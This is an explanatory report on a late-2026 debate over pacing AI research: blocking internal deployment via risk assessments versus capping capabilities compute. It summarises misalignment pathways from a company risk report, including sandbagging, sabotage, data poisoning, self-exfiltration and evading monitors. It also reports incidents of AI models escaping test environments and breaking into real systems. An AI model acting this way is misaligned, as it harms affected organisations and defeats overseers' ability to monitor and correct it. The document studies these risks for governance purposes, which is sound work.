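# Compute caps or limits on internal deployment: the November 2026 LessWrong debate on slowing AI research

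## How AI companies use their own models, and what pacing means

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build better ones. In November 2026, a handful of AI researchers and forecasters debated which rule governments or the companies themselves should adopt if they wanted to slow this process. The debate took place mostly on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Some writers wanted to restrict which models a company may use for its own research. Others preferred to limit how much computing power ("compute") a company may use to make its models more capable. This section starts with what companies do with a new model before releasing it to the public, because the debate is hard to follow without that background.

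### What a model does inside its company

When a company finishes training a model, its own staff can start using it well before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. A slightly wider definition suits the November debate, because a company can keep using a model for its own research after customers have it. Here, internal deployment means a company's use of its own model for work other than testing that model, such as fixing a bug in the training code.

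The most familiar internal use of AI models is writing code. By January 2026, when Kwon and Casper wrote, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Kwon and Casper also describe internal systems that may have permission to change experimental code and launch training runs, which lets a model set up an experiment, start it and read the results. Models also produce training data, for instance by attempting thousands of problems so that a successor can learn from the graded attempts. They help evaluate successors too, by marking answers or searching long transcripts for misbehaviour. For some of this work, staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including dangerous ones that the public version would refuse.

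Capabilities research is the work that makes AI systems more capable. It consists of experiments, data generation and training, plus the model use that supports them. The boundary with safety research is blurry. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, says that most research will probably be a mixture of the two, and that a regulator would probably find it very hard to separate them.

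AI development might keep speeding up through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. Suppose a hypothetical company needs twelve months to get from model N to model N+1. People spend six of those months writing code and analysing results, and the other six waiting for experiments and training runs to finish on the company's chips. (In practice the two overlap.) If model N does the coding and analysis three times as fast as people, that work takes two months instead of six, and N+1 arrives after eight months instead of twelve. N+1 is better at engineering and does the same work six times as fast as people, so N+2 follows seven months later.

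However fast the models code, the six months of waiting in the example remain unless the models also get better at choosing which experiments are worth running. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published a long report on the subject in August 2026, calls this skill research taste and finds the evidence of improvement in it less clear than for software engineering. The two parts of the twelve months, coding and waiting, correspond roughly to the two kinds of rule in the November debate. Making a company do its research with an older model lengthens the coding, while limiting its compute lengthens the waiting and some of the coding, since running thousands of copies of a model also takes chips.

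OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. IFP cites an open-ended safety research project, with five to seven days allowed, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement against 23% for two human researchers. The result is striking, but it covers one problem and doesn't show how much faster the whole company moves. IFP found limited and conflicting evidence on that larger question. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its recent Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August. IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only keep the existing trend going.

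Amodei was less hesitant a month later. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Some of the difference might be because a chief executive can see internal models and research that outside testers may never see, which also makes the claim harder to check.

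People in the debate call the cause of that difference in view the internal-public gap. It is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best publicly available one. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was newly released, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By November some Anthropic and OpenAI employees feared that their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The gap can also be negative, if a company has to offer a model to the public before its own researchers may work with it, as several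 people in the debate would like.

### Why the rules looked at public release first

Safety researchers had noticed the problem well before the letters and essays of 2026. In April 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a primer on it, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The primer predicted that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and might never release some of them. The reasoning was mostly economic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a company that automates their work pulls ahead of its competitors and then has less reason to show them what it has.

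Stix and colleagues thought that governance of this kind of use appeared to be absent, mainly because policymakers had concentrated on products. The wording of the law was not the main obstacle. The researchers reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release in most of them. Some definitions explicitly included internal use.

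Kwon and Casper, writing nine months later, trace this to habits borrowed from product regulation, where a firm's duties begin at the sale because the danger comes from what buyers do with the product. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, which generates evidence without any inspector's help. A model that only employees use produces no such evidence. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, inspectors are on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

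They compared the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps:

- Unclear scope. Under the federal bill, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally. The California and New York laws do address internal use, but they rely on terms such as "extensively" without defining them. The EU's rules appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those it builds and uses solely for scientific research.
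- Static compliance checks. Companies can retrain and reconnect internal models continuously, with no release date to mark a new version. In California and New York they must summarise internal use every quarter, and neither law defines which changes call for an update in between.
- Missing information. Regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist or what they can do. Under the federal bill they could demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which company to investigate.

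The information gap seems the hardest of these to fix, because regulators need information to oversee internal use, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. A legislature can amend a vague definition, but a rule about internal models is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether the company is following it. Every proposal in the November debate has this problem.

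### The open letter

The word "pacing" came into common use on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by the time IFP wrote about it in August. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

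The signatories say AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

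Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first day in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The letter is good evidence that many leaders of the field wanted the option of a slowdown, but weak evidence of what the typical employee thought.

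The statement doesn't show which slowdown the signatories wanted, because they never defined pacing. They didn't specify which activities to restrict, at what capability level to start, how much delay to impose or who would decide. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause and complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to today's security breaches or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice, since people with very different views of the danger could all sign. He was probably right, but the ambiguity also left signatories free to support incompatible policies, and IFP soon pointed out that "pacing" could cover many of them.

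Later attempts to define pacing differ. The AI Futures Project defines it as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a specified capability level, and its options include a temporary halt. Amodei, in his September essay, excludes a halt to training. He argues that companies should take enough time to align their models (get them to act as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. IFP would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and push any company that crossed one to shift resources towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. As late as 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

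In all these versions, pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which companies develop AI systems of a given capability. The delay is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so progress under pacing could still be faster than it is today, as IFP notes. A full pause is the extreme case, though Leicht and others prefer to keep the two terms distinct.

### The participants and the dates

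Most of the ideas in the November debate had appeared in the AI Futures Project's August post, which the project's staff wrote in about a week and described as tentative. Besides the temporary halt, the post suggested minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, an age limit on the models that companies use for AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. In November, people began to choose among these proposals and fill in the details.

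Three of the main participants, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, belong to the AI Futures Project. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, and Amodei both work at Anthropic, which these rules would bind. Anna Wang and Jacob Brinton posted on LessWrong as individuals, and Wang noted that the views were not those of an employer. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast with a large following in the AI industry.

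- 10 November: a proposal for independently audited disclosures of how AI companies divide their compute.
- 11 November: Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum testing period before internal use.
- 17 November: Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capabilities research to other uses.
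- By 24 November: Hubinger, in a short post on *evhub's Shortform*, favours blocking internal deployment over reallocating compute.
- 24 November: Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh limits on compute against limits on which models may do AI research.
- 24 November: Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, argues that companies should use only publicly released models for internal research.
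- 30 November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement.
- 2 December: Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts Amodei's waiting period and adds public release as a condition.

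## Blocking internal deployment when the assessed risk is too high

AI companies already withhold some models from the public because they consider them too dangerous to release. Hubinger would also restrict the use of such models by the companies' own staff. As Lifland and Dean describe his November post, he prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute out of capabilities research, and he mostly discusses blocking as part of a system based on risk assessment. Under such a system, a company may test a new model but may not use it for work until its risk has been assessed as acceptably low.

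### When to block, and who decides

Hubinger's position combines separate choices about when and how to slow a company down. He would do so when assessors find too much risk, whereas a cap on research compute applies whatever they find. He would restrict the use of the model, whereas Dean and Larsen would shift chips towards customers and safety research. A government could combine these differently, for instance by cutting a company's research compute whenever one of its models fails an assessment. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) similarly sorts pacing proposals by whether the slowdown depends on some condition and which research inputs it restricts. Lifland and Dean's comparison leaves out the condition and treats limits on models as a separate policy, so it can't show whether risk assessment is a good trigger.

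Blocking a model seems to suit a risk assessment better than cutting compute, because an assessment concerns one particular model. If assessors suspect that a model is quietly doing bad work on safety research, a block takes it off that work, while a compute cut only leaves it with fewer chips. Companies might also accept a block more readily than a cap that applies from the first day, because a block burdens them little as long as their models pass. But it also doesn't slow anything down during that time.

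Somebody also has to decide when the risk is low enough. The clearest description of how this might work comes from a critic, Alek Westover, who exchanged comments with Hubinger under the November post. In the regime described in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. This is stricter than a block on internal use alone, which would let the company keep training the next model.

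A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case has to explain why the tests a system passed are enough, not just list them. The block would lift once the auditors accepted the argument, perhaps because the company had added safeguards, retrained the model or found better evidence.

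### Anthropic's August risk report

The nearest thing to such a safety case may be Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published on 14 August that covers the company's models as of 15 July. These included Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for its own use and considers slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 is the kind of model Hubinger's rule is meant for. Anthropic already has a process for reviewing models before internal deployment, which the *Risk Report* describes.

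The part on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic asks whether a model with access to important systems might deliberately tamper with them, or with people's decisions, in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. It considers eight ways this could happen, which an explainer on LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, groups in pairs:

- holding back effort on safety research, or actively sabotaging it
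- planting hidden flaws in code, or poisoning training data, to help future misaligned models
- copying itself to outside computers, or running undetected inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

expected harm = (chance that it occurs) × (harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm left after safeguards)

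It then adds up the results for three kinds of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be "pervasive", appearing across a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent", appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The explainer's ratings are roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share left after safeguards |
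|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threat well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

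Most of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Finding no sign of sabotage is good evidence that there is none only if the model can't hide what it is doing. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing the reasoning down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert abilities might recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one did.

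Claim 5 includes the argument that a misaligned model used internally would probably attempt harm more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond in time. Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the part about monitoring. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had unintended access to the internet, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. Mowshowitz complains that the company noticed nothing until this search, which it ran only because of the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search also missed a fourth case, from January.

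Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models are malicious. They do provide fairly good evidence that a company can overlook such incidents in its own logs for months.

Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7, arguing that having an answer to eight dangers Anthropic thought of itself tells us little about those it didn't think of. Anthropic's definition of the threat leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, but Mowshowitz thinks much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental damage of this kind.

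The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low". Under Hubinger's rule, staff could have kept using Model 2 if the regulator accepted a rating of "low", but not if it required "very low".

A strict block would also forbid properly monitored pilot use inside the company, which Mowshowitz considers a valuable way to find out how a model behaves. The rule would probably need an exception for small pilots, with a limit on their size so that they couldn't grow into ordinary use.

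### Outside reviewers and Amodei's principle

A company's judgement of its own model needs a second opinion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided one for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but had no wider access to the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all of its conclusions. Still, an auditor whose client can veto publication has much less power than one who can block a model.

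METR had much better access for its work on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers.

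Anthropic's worry is reasonable, and it would apply to any blocking rule. A few auditors could see enough to reach a verdict, and legislators, rivals and the public would have to trust them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so good access alone doesn't produce a clear answer.

Amodei puts risk assessment requirements first among five elements that he thinks effective legislation needs. Testing and auditing come next, followed by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some of these evaluators. He notes that Anthropic has long supported assessment requirements for commercially released models. To meet Hubinger's aims, a law would also have to cover models like Model 2, which the company has no plans to sell. It would also have to attach a consequence to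 a bad result, because otherwise a company could publish an alarming assessment and keep using the model.

### Westover's objections

Westover objects to using a deployment's assessed danger to decide when a company slows down, but not to assessing risk itself.

Part of Westover's argument would hold even if assessments were perfect. He imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether deploying a given model in a given way would directly cause harm. A company could use the box to avoid every such deployment and still discover methods that make dangerous models easy to build, which thieves could then steal. Westover thinks foreign governments could steal such methods today, and he cites security incidents at Anthropic.

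Blocking internal deployment meets this objection better than blocking public release does, because a company that can't use its best model for research will probably make fewer discoveries worth stealing. Assessors could also count theft as one of the risks. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a ceiling on assessed risk, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes as monthly. A ceiling on the risk from everything a company does in a month could presumably take its security into account. Westover concedes that bad security might not justify a pause right now if somewhat better models would help to fix it.

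He also thinks the rule would take effect too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, which is a bad idea even if you know exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than you thought. Other companies and countries will find it hard to believe a promise to stop once things get dangerous, while a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, shows that it is serious. A pause that starts when an assessor finds the risk too high might also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

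One reply is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level of risk. An early-warning threshold like Anthropic's is meant to do this, but METR's doubts about the July models suggest that a company can pass such a threshold without everyone agreeing that it has. Another reply is that slowing down now also has downsides, and Anthropic and METR both judged the catastrophic risk from automated research with those models to be low. If they are right, there is still a safety margin. Neither reply makes a company's commitment to stop more credible, because under a conditional rule the company can't prove that it will stop until a model fails the assessment, and by then stopping may be very expensive.

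Westover also objects that once a model has dangerous capabilities, nobody knows what argument for its safety should convince an auditor, even in theory. Anthropic's report partly supports this. Much of its reasoning depends on what current models can't do, above all hide things, and such arguments get weaker as models improve.

Taken alone, though, this objection implies that the rule would be very strict. If the company has to prove safety and nobody knows how to, the model stays blocked. Westover lists this as a lesser worry. He notes that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first or delay the technology's benefits. But his main prediction is that dangerous models would get through, which requires the auditors to approve them without proof of safety.

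The outcome depends a lot on how much pressure auditors face to approve. Westover expects them to rely on unprincipled judgements about confusing and controversial arguments, while companies push hard to continue. Companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. He adds that without a clear standard, auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

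In 2025, Greenblatt complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had relaxed a security requirement about a week before announcing that it had put the corresponding protections in place. The original requirement covered theft of model weights by employees, and the change exempted employees with any access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't so sure. Mowshowitz now expects any leading company to adjust a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model even if it crosses no formal threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

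In these cases, companies are judging themselves, which is the main reason to give the decision to someone else. Amodei's auditors and embedded evaluators would help, provided the company could neither dismiss them nor veto their findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of Amodei's further proposal that companies remain liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Permission to deploy would then give a company less legal protection. Mowshowitz doubts that liability is enough on its own, and it seems especially weak against a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

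Companies would lobby against a fixed limit too, but it is much easier to see that a company has used a forbidden model than that an auditor was too lenient. This is probably why Westover would start with fixed limits on models or compute as a stopgap, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. Under this plan, governments would later weigh risk assessments alongside other considerations when setting the pace of AI research.

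Blocking might also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company can lose the use of its best model because the model behaved badly in a cybersecurity test, it has a reason to run fewer such tests and to keep the model away from outside users who might find problems. People would then know less about what the best models can do. Compulsory testing, the second of Amodei's principles, is a fairly good answer to the incentive to test less. It does less about the incentive to withhold models from the public, since no testing programme resembles what millions of users will try.

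### When a safe model speeds up research

Suppose honest, competent auditors clear a model, A, because it shows no sign of sabotage and the safeguards look sound. The company then sets thousands of copies of A to work on capabilities research, and A's successor, B, arrives long before anyone can assess it properly.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough sense of the speeds involved:

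rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI models. If A multiplies research labour by ten while the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast, since 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. A successor that would have taken 26 weeks then takes a little over seven. Say that an assessment takes 14 weeks. With A's help the company finishes B in week 7, C in week 15 and D in week 22, while the verdict on B arrives in week 21. (This is generous to A, because training runs take time however fast the research goes.)

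A strict block stops the speed-up from compounding, because B can't help build C, and C can't help build D. But the company keeps the speed it gained from A, and it accumulates untested models that are each more capable than the last. Thieves could steal them, and the pressure on the auditors to clear the backlog would grow every week.

Fourteen weeks is a plausible figure. Anthropic's report covered its models up to a set date, and METR published its review of the misalignment section about 14 weeks after that date and its review of the automated research section about 16 weeks after. Auditors with a legal deadline and more staff could surely go faster. However, Wang points out that some problems of more capable models, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, are harder to bring out in a short test, so auditors may well need more time even as they have less of it.

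The assessors could avoid the problem by refusing to clear A because it would speed up research too much. Anthropic already treats automated research as a separate category of risk and measures it against a doubling of the pre-AI rate of progress. But AI's effect on the pace of research is hard to measure. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, but puts AI's share below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, and Tadepalli argues that the extra chips explain part of the speed-up. An assessor would have a harder task, because they would have to predict the effect of one new model before anyone had used it.

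Alternatively, the rule could forbid the company from training B further until the auditors reach a verdict. Wang considered adding a similar restriction to her proposed minimum testing period but decided against it, because developers would submit fewer intermediate versions for testing if each submission stopped their training, and ideas for better algorithms would accumulate during the pause and make the next jump larger. Westover's description of safety-case-based pacing halts development only after the auditors reject a company's argument, which they haven't done in this example. Amodei lists speed limits on recursive self-improvement as a principle separate from risk assessment, which at least allows for a case where every model passes and the research still goes too fast.

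## Capping the share of compute spent on capabilities research

On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed capping the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute among uses, and outside auditors would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other work, mainly safety research and serving customers. The cap would slow a company down even if all its models passed inspection. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

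### What counts as capabilities compute

Compute counts as capabilities compute if it is used for work that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also makes models safer. This covers all capabilities research, from experiments to final training runs, and the model use that supports it. If an engineer asks an internal coding agent to speed up a training run, the compute used to run the agent also counts.

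Including experiments makes the cap much stronger than a limit on training runs alone. Lifland had argued a week earlier that limiting training runs would let unused algorithms accumulate. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by six weeks while its research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer.

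Counting mixed work as capabilities research could restrict a lot of safety work, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. Suppose researchers find a way to make a model follow long instructions more faithfully. This makes the model easier to control but also better at engineering, so all the compute used for the project counts towards the cap. Safety researchers with projects like this would have to compete with the capabilities teams for a small allowance of compute. But if mixed work didn't count, companies would have an obvious reason to find a safety purpose in everything they do.

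*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets two requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets both requirements counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety and leaves room for public access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would much rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they don't much mind how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. They add that if the exclusions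 for narrow safety work and narrow product development proved too hard to apply, dropping them would make the definition easier to enforce.

The AI Futures Project had tried to avoid the classification problem in August. Companies would spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on "transparent" safety research, with the code and results published. A company that did capabilities research with the transparent share would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The drawback is that researchers might keep the company's best code and algorithms out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The project therefore suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it once the research was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. (Gan's economic model, which the report takes up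 later, asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.)

Those minimums leave only 5% for capabilities research. In its modelling, the project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capabilities research, doubling the effective share. A small amount of misclassified capabilities work therefore matters more under a tighter cap.

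Dean and Larsen also count customer use as capabilities compute whenever its output feeds into training, even if the output is paraphrased first. A company can train on its customers' conversations, or it can have an outside firm use the public model to generate and grade training data, then collect that data. In August the project had instead wanted companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data.

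### From 66% of compute to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with a hypothetical company, before and after it moves compute out of capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
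| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research (the first two rows) falls from 66% of compute to 20%, less than a third of what it had before. Customers get 32 of the 46 percentage points this frees. Compute for the safeguard classifiers grows roughly in step with customer use, presumably because there are more conversations to check. Compute for safety research nearly triples, as long as the research has almost no effect on capabilities.

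Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a slightly tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By this they mean the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They published only about six weeks before that start date, which leaves almost no time to pass a law, so companies would probably have to begin voluntarily.

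Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover or to deal with the other problems of recursive self-improvement. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, and they suggest two existing plans for an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S. Lifland explained this pessimism in December, saying he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up safety research. He therefore thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Someone who expects alignment to be easier could reasonably think a year would do a lot of good by itself.

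The August post conceded that capping research at a constant percentage gains most of its time at relatively low capability levels. Extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and the available AIs can help more with safety research. Suppose an intelligence explosion has three stages that would take twelve, six and three months at full speed. If a cap makes every stage take three times as long, it adds 24 months to the first stage but only six to the last.

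A regulator could tighten the cap as models improve, and the AI Futures Project suggested measuring capabilities to do this. That would make the rule more complicated and give companies a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. Spending more time at low capability levels also has an advantage if companies can't protect their models from theft, because a stolen model would be less capable.

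In August, the project's staff disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately. Some thought it would clearly be good, and others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. By 10 November, Lifland was writing that companies should start pacing as soon as possible.

### Why progress slows less than compute

Cutting a company's research compute to a tenth would probably not make progress ten times slower. A simple growth model shows why. It measures the capability of a company's best model by its effective training compute, E, which is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train an equally good model with 2025 software. T is the amount of computation the training hardware performs each year, and S is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much 2025-style training each operation is worth. E then grows at the rate

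E′ = T × S

If software is ten times as efficient as in 2025, a year of training on the same chips adds ten times as much to E.

Many forecasting models instead multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current software. This works badly for a sudden cut in compute, because the company keeps its old model but needs chips to benefit from a new algorithm. Dividing its past compute by ten overestimates the slowdown, since it assumes the company loses the model it already has. If past compute is left unchanged, the forecast underestimates the slowdown by assuming that every new algorithm improves all the old training without using any more compute.

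Dividing the equation by E gives the growth rate of capability:

E′/E = T × S / E

On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth of its previous value while S and E stay the same, so progress becomes ten times slower. But researchers keep improving the software. For a while S grows faster than E, and the growth rate of E recovers. The recovery stops when E and S grow at the same percentage rate, so in the long run the speed of progress depends on how fast the company can improve its software.

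Software improves according to

S′/S = R / S^b

where R is research effort and b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, they never get harder. If b is 1, doubling the efficiency of the software means that the same effort produces percentage gains half as fast.

Suppose the tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort k-fold. k is probably less than 10, because research also depends on labour. Let N be the long-run slowdown, comparing a company after the cut with an uncut one when both have reached the same capability level. The company after the cut has a tenth of the training hardware and grows N times more slowly. From the growth equation, its software must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has had to find more improvements to get to the same place, which makes the next one (10/N)^b times as hard to find. Its software progress is therefore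 slower for two reasons, less effort and harder problems:

N = k × (10/N)^b

Multiplying both sides by N^b and taking the root gives

N = k^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

If b is 0, N equals k, so progress slows only as much as research effort does. If b is very large, better software can't make up for the missing chips and N approaches 10.

For an illustration, take k = 4 and b = 1. Then N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. When the company after the cut reaches a given capability level, its software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the uncut company's was at that level. Further improvements are therefore 1.6 times as hard to find, and the company has a quarter of the research effort to find them with. With k still at 4, other values of b give:

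| b | Long-run slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| Very large | close to 10 |

Simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, modified to use the first equation, gave a median slowdown of about 6 and an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. With the other parameters at their median estimates, N stayed between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the capability level at the time of the cut. Most of the uncertainty came from how fast software is improving today. The estimate of how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute, another important input, came from a poll of AI researchers, which is fairly weak evidence.

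The figure of 6 is relative to a company that also stops adding chips and staff at the moment of the cut. The model assumes that research responds to compute the same way across the whole tenfold range, which might be wrong today, when people still do much of the work. In simulations of a cut two years before AI fully automates coding, the median fell to about 5. The model also treats training as one continuous run, which probably makes the estimate too low. Real companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, and this takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

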